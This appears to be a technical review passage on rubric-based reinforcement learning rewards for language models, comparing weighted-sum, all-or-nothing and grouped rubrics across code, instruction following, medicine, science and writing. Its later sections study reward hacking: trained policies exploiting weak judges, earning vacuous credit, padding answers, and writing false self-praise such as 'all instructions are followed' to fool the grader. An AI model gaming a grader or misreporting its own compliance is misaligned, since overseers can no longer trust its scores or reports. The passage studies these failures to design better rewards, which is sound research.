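$\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the model's parameters before and after the update. A positive $\Delta$ means the update moved the policy toward the correct program.

In groups without a correct program, partial credit produced an update of normal size, but the changes in the correct program's probability clustered near zero. Adding a rewritten version of the correct program to the group raised the original's probability noticeably more, under either reward.

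This is partly because reinforcing or discouraging some programs in a group made the correct solution more probable, while reinforcing or discouraging others made it less probable, so the effects tended to cancel. One problem was to compute the product of all the numbers in a grid except one, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program multiplied everything into one enormous integer and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to a workable method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Under the pass-rate reward, the brute-force program scored higher, even though it needed a different method and the other program needed only a small fix.

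To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted programs with fixable errors as helpful and those with the wrong algorithm, a heuristic or an inefficient approach as harmful. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. The figure stayed between 29% and 37% when they changed the instructions or used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

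They also counted groups in which GRPO reinforced a harmful program while discouraging a helpful one. This happened in 57% of groups in the original analysis, but in only 22–27% when GPT-5.4 sorted the programs. The pass rate is therefore often misleading, but how often depends on what counts as a near miss. The pass rate still ranked the best programs correctly, or tied them, in most groups, so frequent misranking may not fully explain the weak updates.

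All the unit tests for a problem check the same task on different inputs, and a fundamentally wrong program can pass most of them. Rubric criteria usually describe different requirements. The hiking response that met six of seven criteria only needed its headers reformatted, so its high score accurately reflected that it was nearly finished. Partial credit may be a better guide on such rubrics than on code. It is likely to mislead again when one criterion depends on getting the whole approach right, as when a rubric requires a correct diagnosis.

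### Metrics, starting points and single runs

All the scores from He and colleagues and from Li and colleagues count only fully successful responses, which may have favored the all-or-nothing reward. *Rubrics to Tokens* offers a partial check, because it also reports the average share of constraints met on three of its benchmarks. The all-or-nothing reward led in six of nine comparisons on this metric as well:

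| Model | IFEval, fractional | IFEval, all-or-nothing | IFBench, fractional | IFBench, all-or-nothing | AdvancedIF, fractional | AdvancedIF, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 | 88.6 | 33.4 | 35.5 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4 | 85.1 | 29.9 | 33.1 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 77.8 | 83.3 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |

The fractional reward lost more often than it won even on the quantity it directly rewards, so the match between reward and metric can't explain that result. However, several of these differences are tiny, including the strict reward's 0.06-point lead on AdvancedIF with Llama3.2-3B.

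The choice of starting models may also have helped the strict reward. Llama 4 Maverick already met every criterion on about half of the AdvancedIF prompts. If it had that chance of success on every training prompt, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would tie, by the tie formula. The smaller models started with full-compliance rates between 22% and 83%, depending on the benchmark. At 22%, about 14% of groups would tie. Ties would be more common in practice because prompts vary in difficulty, but these policies were far from the point where an all-or-nothing reward gives almost no signal.

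In the programming experiment, even after all-or-nothing training, the models found no correct program in 16 attempts on between 41% and 70% of the test problems. A strict reward would have nothing to reinforce on those problems, yet the models trained with partial credit solved no more of them.

None of the three papers reports repeating a training run with different random seeds. Differences of one or two points could therefore come from chance, and the unstable Llama run shows that a single run can dominate an average. The direction of the difference is fairly consistent across models, tasks and research groups, which is better evidence than any one margin. This consistency supports the all-or-nothing reward as a strong default when the policy already succeeds fairly often and only complete success counts, but it doesn't show that partial credit always does worse.

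### High rubric scores without the right conclusion

The gap between partial and full success can be wider on long scientific tasks. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, without training them, on 21 problems in single-cell biology, which measures the activity of individual cells. Given raw or nearly raw data from published studies, the agents had to reach a specific scientific conclusion. A program checked whether the final answer matched exactly. Separately, up to four language-model judges used rubrics to score whether the agent had completed the key steps of the analysis.

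Of 1,068 completed runs, 1,066 received some rubric credit, but only 125 (11.7%) reached the right conclusion. Successful runs averaged a rubric score of 75.9%, while failed runs still averaged 58.7%. A randomly chosen successful run would outscore a randomly chosen failed one about 77% of the time. The score therefore helps distinguish successes from failures, but even among the 106 runs in the top tenth by rubric score, only 47 succeeded.

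Random disagreement between the judges is unlikely to be the main reason, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.90. The agents often completed many steps correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. In the melanoma tasks, for example, they tended to pick the immune cells that the literature associates with fighting tumors, though the question required them to combine evidence of which cells had touched the tumor with evidence of which had multiplied.

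These rubrics score the steps of an analysis, not the final answer, so a run could in principle meet every criterion and still fail. Multiplying the criteria together would not fix that unless the rubric also included the conclusion. A reward based only on the conclusion would have given every response 0 on five of the 21 problems, because no agent succeeded on them in any run.

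## Training runs in medicine, science, dialogue and writing

In instruction following and programming, changing the reward rule usually moved scores by a few points. The effect was much larger in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which trained models on medical questions using the same criteria under several reward rules. With a weighted sum, training raised the model's rubric score but made its answers much less suited to the people asking.

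### The setup and the two measures

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps on groups of eight responses. Each policy trained on one domain. The medical, dialogue and writing rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a large dataset of rubrics written by language models, and the science rubrics came from the dataset that Gunjal and colleagues built for RaR. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for the 4B model, averaged over three random seeds.

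Both medical measures come from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's full, conversation-specific rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on 34 more general criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether an answer asks for missing context or makes an emergency referral clearly. The policies trained on neither set of criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both measures, while a judge from a different model family, Doubao, supplied the training rewards.

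With the weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model had the same problem, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had reported a similar reversal a few months earlier, but attributed it to what the rubrics left out.

Most of the drop in appropriateness came early in training. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, the score on a sample of 300 prompts fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint and ended at 23.8.

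The clearest examples are very short prompts. One user writes only, "My baby has a fever." Of the two physicians' criteria that apply, one requires suitably urgent advice that is neither alarmist nor too wordy, and the other requires the response to either ask about missing details or give advice that covers the likely situations. The policy trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,890 characters and met neither criterion.

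Published papers often present coverage scores as main results. For instance, *RubricHub* highlights that its training pipeline raised Qwen3-14B's HealthBench score above GPT-5's. The trained model may not have had the same problem, but its HealthBench score alone isn't enough to rule it out.

### Conjunctive groups and failure clauses

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes Protocol-level Rubrics (ProRubric). Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. It replaces the criteria in each group with a paragraph describing what a good answer achieves, followed by a failure clause listing what makes an answer fail. Each group's weight is the combined weight of its original criteria. During training, the judge gives each group one yes/no verdict, and the reward is the weighted share of groups met.

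One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, and ProRubric turns these criteria into four groups.

| Group | Weight | An answer fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | Omits urgent medical evaluation, omits advice not to eat or drink, or treats the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless explanations, states a definite diagnosis, or doesn't explain how the two pains could be linked |
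| Expected tests | 36 | Doesn't outline the tests, or leaves out CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon, or ends without repeating the main safety message |

One of the original criteria, with a weight of 9, is to avoid stating a single diagnosis as certain. An answer that fails only this criterion loses 9/233 of the reward (about 4%) under the weighted sum, but 118/233 (about 51%) under ProRubric, because it fails the second group.

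ProRubric limits compensation within a group but still allows it between groups. An answer that fails emergency recognition and passes everything else earns 174/233, or 0.747. The failure clauses can also be strict about details. An answer that sends the patient to the emergency room still fails the first group if it doesn't mention eating and drinking.

ProRubric both groups the criteria and rewrites them. To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers trained a version that kept the groups and weights but gave the judge the original criteria, word for word, with an instruction that all of them must hold.

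### The alternatives compared

The researchers trained several other versions on the same medical prompts. One used implicit aggregation, the method from RaR in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Another kept ProRubric's groups but had the judge score each one from 0 to 3, so an answer could earn one-third or two-thirds of a group's credit. Another rewrote the entire rubric as one description with a single pass/fail verdict.

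| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in conjunctive groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with graded credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One pass/fail verdict on everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

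Every alternative beat the weighted sum on both measures. On appropriateness, the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of seed, since the worst run of any alternative scored 31.9 and the best weighted-sum run scored 28.4. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness, so the wording of the medical criteria can't be the whole problem.

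The alternatives are hard to tell apart. ProRubric's three runs scored 39.8, 36.2 and 34.5 on appropriateness, a wider spread than the differences between most rows of the table. Failure clauses seem to help a little, since removing them lowered the score on all three seeds, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. This test probably understates their effect, because the researchers deleted only sentences with explicit failure wording and left other warnings in.

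### Partial credit or itemized credit

Graded credit did as well as binary credit, within the variation between seeds. The holistic score, which has ten levels and no rule that one failure cancels the rest, also matched ProRubric. At 8B it scored 47.6 on appropriateness, against 45.8 for ProRubric. The table therefore doesn't show that strict rules beat partial credit, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't claim that binary credit is better. None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

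A judge that rates an answer as a whole, or one broad aspect of it, can detect that a list of loosely related tests doesn't help the patient. If the judge only checks whether the answer mentions a particular test, it has to mark that criterion as met whenever the test is on the list. The summed reward then includes credit for the mention regardless of the rest of the answer.

The single-verdict version is closest to an all-or-nothing reward. The responses tied in about two-thirds of its groups, but it still matched ProRubric on appropriateness. Its coverage was lower than ProRubric's, which fits the theory that ties slow learning, but higher than the weighted sum's.

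However, the judge gave one all-or-nothing verdict on a rewritten description with a failure clause, instead of checking the original checklist's 30 or so requirements separately. Multiplying 30 verdicts would have been far harsher. If the criteria were independent and each was met 70% of the time, almost every group would tie at zero. The judge must have applied the merged description more leniently.

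The conjunctive groups may also have been less strict in practice than on paper, because the judge and not the code enforces the conjunction.

### Editing answers before training

The researchers also tested how different edits to an answer change each reward, without training a model. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 training prompts, made one kind of edit at a time, and had the judge score the edited answers. In one edit, the answer names a checklist item without analyzing it. The table gives the average change in reward, where 100 is the full reward.

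| Edit | Weighted sum | Conjunctive groups | ProRubric | Graded credit | Holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysis | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| Add a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −2.7 | −4.5 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

Naming an item raised the score by 7.3 points under the weighted sum but had no measurable effect when the same criteria were in conjunctive groups. This is direct evidence that the weighted sum rewards partial-credit farming, and it doesn't depend on anything that happens during training. A needless test barely changed the weighted-sum score but lowered the ProRubric score by almost six points.

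All of the rewards look worse in the third row. Dropping the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points under the weighted sum and by only 2.2 under ProRubric. Paraphrasing, which should make no difference, changed it by about one point. So the alternatives are better at withholding credit for empty additions than at penalizing essential omissions, although such omissions are the usual argument for conjunctive rules.

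Adding relevant, correct material that nobody asked for also raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points, about three times as much as naming an item. In a follow-up on 35 medical answers, adding a larger amount of such material raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8. This helps explain why ProRubric slowed the decline in appropriateness without stopping it. After training with ProRubric, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 after training with the weighted sum.

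### Length, KL penalties and weights

The answers grew so much that their length might explain the low appropriateness score. The researchers trained another policy on the weighted sum with half the response limit, and its answers were 42% shorter. Appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1, and coverage fell to 30.4. These answers averaged 6,800 characters, which is shorter than ProRubric's, but they scored almost ten points lower on appropriateness. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment doesn't show how the weighted sum would do at the original length.

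A KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, gave a more complicated result.

| KL coefficient | Weighted sum: appropriateness | Weighted sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

With the weighted sum, a small penalty removed most of the gain in coverage and barely improved appropriateness. The largest penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the policy from changing much. With ProRubric, a coefficient of 0.01 was a reasonable compromise that kept 3.9 points of extra coverage but lost 6.1 points of appropriateness. Before running these experiments, the researchers predicted that ProRubric would lead on appropriateness by at least 10 points at a coefficient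 of 0.005 and at least 5 at 0.04. The first prediction held, but the lead at 0.04 was only 4.3 points.

Reweighting the criteria did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave a negative weight to criteria that required needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than before. Only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical, so the others could still make up most of the reward even after the critical ones were tripled in weight.

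The training data did not cause the low appropriateness scores. Supervised fine-tuning on responses released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3, whereas every policy trained on a rubric reward scored below the untrained model's 54.1. The fine-tuned model also scored about as well as ProRubric on HealthBench as a whole. Its scores fell on other tests, including by 12 points on the science test GPQA-Diamond at the 8B model size, where the policies trained with reinforcement learning gained about seven.

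### A second set of medical and science runs

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same failure with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a different judge. After training on RubricHub's medical prompts with a weighted-sum reward, the model covered 35.7% of the rubric, up from 22.6%, and its answers were almost four times as long. GPT-5.4, which did not see the rubric, preferred the new answers to the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time. On science prompts, it preferred the new answers 38.6% of the time.

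They then added two general criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. The win rate rose only to 4.3% in medicine and 42.5% in science. This is less encouraging than the result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where adding one criterion raised appropriateness under the weighted sum by about eight points. That criterion's weight may explain part of the difference. It weighed as much as an average ProRubric group, so it accounted for between a sixth and a third of the total reward.

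The solution that Ryu and colleagues propose, FORK, keeps the weighted sum but combines it with a measure of precision. A language model splits the answer into sentences and decides which ones are both necessary and correct, and precision $P$ is their share. If $C$ is the usual weighted coverage, the simplest version of the reward is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$R_{\text{FORK}} = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

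A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. An answer with 80% coverage and 20% precision scores 0.32, while one with 50% for both scores 0.50. The medical model trained with this reward won 68.0% of comparisons against the untrained model and still covered 32.5% of the rubric.

FORK narrows the conclusion from the ProRubric experiments. Its coverage term still rewards each criterion separately, yet the answers improved. Partial credit therefore seems to do harm when nothing in the reward penalizes the padding it encourages. Ryu and colleagues did not train a model with an all-or-nothing reward, so their results don't show whether one would have worked as well.

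### Different results in different domains

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared domains using another appropriateness measure on 200 prompts in each. The measure has four general criteria: whether the response deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table compares the change on this measure after training with the reward the weighted sum gave for edits before training.

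| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding substance | Appropriateness change, weighted sum | Appropriateness change, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The fall was by far the largest in medicine, where naming items raised the reward most. Many medical criteria can be met just by mentioning something. Science criteria tend to require work, such as deriving a threshold energy from a conserved quantity, and naming an item didn't change the reward in 195 of 300 science answers. The science policy's appropriateness still fell, apparently because its answers elaborated too much. The share of its answers that avoided unhelpful or repeated material fell by about 35 percentage points.

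Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered the whole loss in the one dialogue run tested, but only 2.6 points of an 11.2-point loss in science. The holistic score recovered at most 3.2 points in science, whereas ProRubric averaged 7.5. The rewritten descriptions evidently matter in science, so the claim that aggregation alone causes the damage applies only to medicine and dialogue.

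Writing doesn't fit the pattern. The weighted sum rewards extra substance almost as much in writing as in medicine, yet appropriateness rose by 16 points. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but they leave the question open. Perhaps adding material improves a story more often than it improves a medical answer. Rewarding additions doesn't always make responses worse, and the edit test could not have predicted this result.

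Fan and colleagues also improved a writing model with averaged criteria. They trained Mistral-7B with three seeds on RubricHub writing prompts, each with 31 or 32 criteria, and varied only how they converted the judge's continuous scores before averaging them. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench. Training on the raw scores raised this to 45.8, and training on the judge's probabilities raised it to 48.5. Clipping very high and very low scores, so that no single criterion could dominate the average, raised it to 52.2. All three rewards give partial credit, yet their results differed by up to 6.4 points. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between fractional and all-or-nothing rewards in instruction following, though the scores aren't directly comparable.

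The four domains also differ in their rubrics. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while those in the other three domains are about four times as long and have only positive weights. Rubric length could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of subject.

Users sometimes want broad answers. On ResearchQA, which scores how fully an answer covers a research topic, the policy trained with the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. ProRubric tended to summarize the main approaches and leave out unusual ones that the other policy listed. Across seven ordinary benchmarks in the four domains, ProRubric led by an average of 1.3 points, a much smaller lead than it had on medical appropriateness.

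### How much depends on the judge

All of these scores come from language models, which differ on the size of the drop. By DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, the weighted sum lowered medical appropriateness by 28.1 points. By those of a Doubao model from the same family as the training judge, the loss was only 8.2 points. GPT-5.6-luna gave every system much lower scores, but its medical appropriateness score also fell, from 33.7 to 14.4.

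Scores for the alternatives are less consistent across judges. GPT-5.6-luna scored the original criteria in conjunctive groups at 22.4 and ProRubric at 20.3, which suggests that rewriting the medical criteria may not have helped. The Doubao judge gave the conjunctive groups slightly lower coverage than the weighted sum, 53.7 against 55.8, so the higher coverage in the main table may depend on the judge. The grading may also have favored ProRubric, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote its descriptions and graded the results. This bias is probably small, since descriptions from a different model scored 38.1 with one seed, compared with 39.8 for the originals.

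The disagreement is greatest when judges choose between two whole answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and cases where swapping the order of the answers changed the choice.

| Comparison | Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained against weighted sum | Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
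| | Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| | Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Untrained against ProRubric | Medicine | 33.1% | 80.2% |
| | Science | 1.6% | 59.7% |

In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum, while the other judge almost always preferred the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have put completeness ahead of brevity, even though it failed nearly all of the same answers when it judged redundancy separately. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, but they disagreed about whether training with ProRubric was better than no training.

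Physicians' ratings of the trained models' answers would be the best way to settle this, but the researchers did not collect any. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on answers that physicians had already rated for HealthBench. Its agreement with individual physicians, measured by F1, was 0.62, close to the 0.65 between physicians. Agreement fell to 0.45 on complex responses, compared with 0.57 between physicians, and these policies learned to write that kind of long, detailed answer.

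## Reward hacking observed during rubric training

Most reports of reward hacking come from training runs that used a single reward rule. We can still ask whether a stricter rule would have prevented each failure, and the answer depends on the cause:

- **Compensation:** The judge's verdicts are right, but the response makes up for missing an important criterion by meeting others.
- **A deceived judge:** The judge marks a criterion as met when the response doesn't meet it.
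- **An unnamed fault:** The response gets worse in a way that no criterion mentions.

An all-or-nothing reward directly addresses only compensation, where meeting some criteria makes up for failing others. It uses the same criteria and verdicts as a summed reward, so it can't correct a wrong verdict or penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out.

### The training judge against a panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Scale AI published in May 2026, separates judge errors from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weighted-sum reward in medicine and science. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses with the same rubrics and formula, so any difference in reward came from the judges' verdicts.

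The researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge newly marks criterion $k$ as met, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

| Training judge | Domain | Exploitation rate |
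|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting rates are high, probably in part because a judge's random errors also count as new credit. The increase is better evidence than the starting rates that the policy learned to exploit the weak judge. Medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

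The policy trained with the weak judge improved at first. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's reward peaked near the end of the run. HealthBench scores rose from 21.4 to 29.3, then fell to 27.7. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.6.

The rates for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret because it was about as accurate as the individual panel members when measured against human experts, with F1 scores of about 0.80 in both domains. Some of the credit that the panel rejected may therefore reflect disagreement between similarly accurate judges.

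An all-or-nothing reward would have prevented most of this exploitation, but only by stopping most of the learning. In a sample of 500 prompts, each prompt had an average of 26 criteria, and the untrained model met only 29% of them by weight, so almost every group of responses would have tied at 0.

On shorter rubrics, an all-or-nothing reward gives some protection against isolated judge errors. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts each unmet criterion 15% of the time, independently. A response that misses one criterion then gets the full reward 15% of the time, while one that misses three gets it only 0.3% of the time. This protection disappears if the policy finds a trick that gets the judge to accept many unmet criteria at once.

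### Partial credit inside a single verdict

The judge's most common error was to accept a compound criterion when the response met only part of it. One criterion in the medical data requires a response to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. If a response says only that plasma volume increases and the judge marks the criterion as met, the reward formula receives the same 1 as it would for a complete answer.

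The judge's instructions were to answer "false" if any part of a criterion was unmet, except for examples introduced by phrases like "such as". Even so, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 32.9% of the wrongly credited criteria had a part that the response didn't meet. Another 3.1% required several items, and the response gave too few. In a further 16.6%, the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. Together, these make up more than half of the wrongly credited criteria.

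An all-or-nothing reward would be calculated from the same wrong verdicts. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would help more, because the reward rule would then determine how much credit a partial answer gets.

The other errors had less to do with partial answers. The judge inferred a claim that the response never made (17.9%), checked only that the response was on the right topic (21.1%), or accepted a related but different concept (about 8%).

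### Credit for empty statements

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, studied a more extreme error they call vacuous credit, in which the judge gives credit although the required content is entirely absent. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the answer depends on the region. One criterion requires asking where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

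Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts using a weighted-sum reward. With each of the two training judges, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of stronger judges fell.

They then tested whether the judges' verdicts depended on the required content. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each of 1,000 responses that had been judged correct during training. One version deleted everything that met the target criterion but kept the generic statements, and the other deleted generic statements but kept the required content. The table gives the share of credited criteria that were still credited after each edit.

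| Training judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, deleting the content the criterion asked for reduced credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did. The test overstates the problem if GPT-5.5 sometimes left part of the required content in place, but this would have to have happened very often to explain these results.

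A single vacuous credit can reverse a response's advantage. If the judge credits four responses with 5, 5, 4 and 4 of seven criteria, the fractional rule gives the first response an advantage of +1. If one of its five credits is vacuous, its correct score is 4 and its advantage should be −0.58. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the vacuous credit has no effect because all four responses get 0 either way. But if the judge credits the responses with 7, 6, 6 and 6 and the first response's seventh credit is vacuous, the all-or-nothing rule gives that response an advantage of +1.73 when all four should tie. Fan and Yoon note that such reversals can happen but don't report how often.

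Their solution applies strictness within each criterion. The judge gives three scores from 0 to 1: whether the response satisfies the requirement ($s_k$), whether the required content is present ($c_k$), and whether the evidence supports it ($e_k$). Criterion $k$ then earns only the lowest score:

$$\text{Credit}_k = \min(s_k, c_k, e_k)$$

A response with none of the content a criterion requires should therefore get 0 on that criterion, even if the judge scores satisfaction too generously. The reward is still a sum over criteria, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

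The full method also revises criteria, adjusts weights and rewards responses that let a small model answer factual questions. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 13.02 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard conversations, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the presence and support checks, along with a cap on unsupported responses, lowered the score by 1.22 points. Dr. GRPO, which changes only the training algorithm, scored 13.28. Each configuration had one training run, so these small differences are weak evidence that the checks improve the policy. The deletion test is stronger evidence that the problem exists.

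### Deception under an all-or-nothing reward

He and colleagues, who observed self-praise such as "all instructions are followed" in their experiments, used an all-or-nothing reward by default. Under that rule, fooling the judge on a single question can decide the whole reward. A general claim of success may also influence the judge's answers to every question, so requiring all the answers to be "yes" offers little protection.

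He and colleagues give two examples of what the policy learned to write. In one, a user asks for jokes about the numbers one to ten for a kindergarten class. Without the two criteria against hacking, the policy followed most of its jokes with a note on the requirements they met. It then revised one joke and repeated the whole set until the response broke off. With the added criteria, it wrote five jokes without the notes or repetition.

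The other example compares policies trained with different judges, using a prompt that asks for a child's birthday invitation in the voice of a dragon, with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original Llama 4 Maverick judge ended its invitation by counting the exclamation points, then rewrote the invitation several times. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge wrote one clean invitation but used ten exclamation points, so removing the visible signs of hacking did not make the response fully compliant.

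The two added criteria named faults that the rubrics had left out, and this simple fix may have worked because the reward was all-or-nothing. However, He and colleagues don't report how often self-praise appeared with and without the criteria, or under each reward rule. Similar behavior can also occur when the reward is a sum, since RLCF's policy also learned to score well without answering the request.

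### Faults outside the rubric

Even accurate verdicts can reward a worse response if the rubric omits something important. To test this, the Scale AI researchers compared the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel compared each pair of responses once with the rubric and once without it.

Of the 432 prompts left after excluding ties, a majority of the panel preferred the trained model on 373 when judging with the rubric, and the untrained model on 355 when judging without it. On 304 prompts (70%), the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. The reverse happened on eight.

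The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without using the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these ratings may have made the contrast larger. Judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response.

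The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians. On 237 of 718 untied prompts, or 33%, the panel preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it. It had the opposite preferences on 61. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the other prompts.

The conflict probably arises because the training rubrics mostly reward including content. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error-avoiding criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. HealthBench gives error-avoiding criteria 22.5% of the weight, which may help explain its smaller disagreement.

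Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. But when the policy met more presence-based criteria on a prompt, the proportion of false claims hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to have come mainly from the larger number of claims.

The policy doesn't see the rubric during training, so it also has to guess what the rubric contains. The untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when the researchers put the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 when they didn't. Including more content is one way to meet unseen criteria. An all-or-nothing rule would not remove this incentive and might strengthen it, since a response would have to meet every criterion to earn any reward.

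### Padding and error-avoiding criteria

Ryu and colleagues measured the padding directly by counting useful sentences, defined as those both necessary under the rubric and factually correct. After training on the weighted sum, the share of useful sentences in medical answers fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, while average length rose from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. If useful and useless sentences are about equally long, the amount of useful text roughly doubled, while the rest grew more than fivefold.

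One answer about allergies and coughing twice ended with "Stay well!" and then started again in more detail. A physics answer correctly calculated the work done by a force as $2\pi$, then added a verification step that wrongly called the force conservative. That would make the work zero, so the answer explained away the contradiction before returning to $2\pi$.

Increasing the weight of existing error-avoiding criteria barely helped. The trained model's win rate against the untrained one rose from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical test set, but fell from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench. The answers were almost as long as before, and the share of useful sentences fell slightly, to 24.2%. Many error-avoiding criteria prohibit specific mistakes, such as inventing eligibility rules, so giving them more weight may do little to reduce padding.

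Ryu et al. added two general criteria that covered padding and false claims. These raised the HealthBench win rate from 7.1% to 18.5%, but the medical test answers were still 8,457 characters long. He et al. had more success with an all-or-nothing reward and two added criteria, which covered self-praise and cut-off sentences. The all-or-nothing reward may explain that success, but these flaws are also easier for a judge to recognize than unnecessary medical detail.

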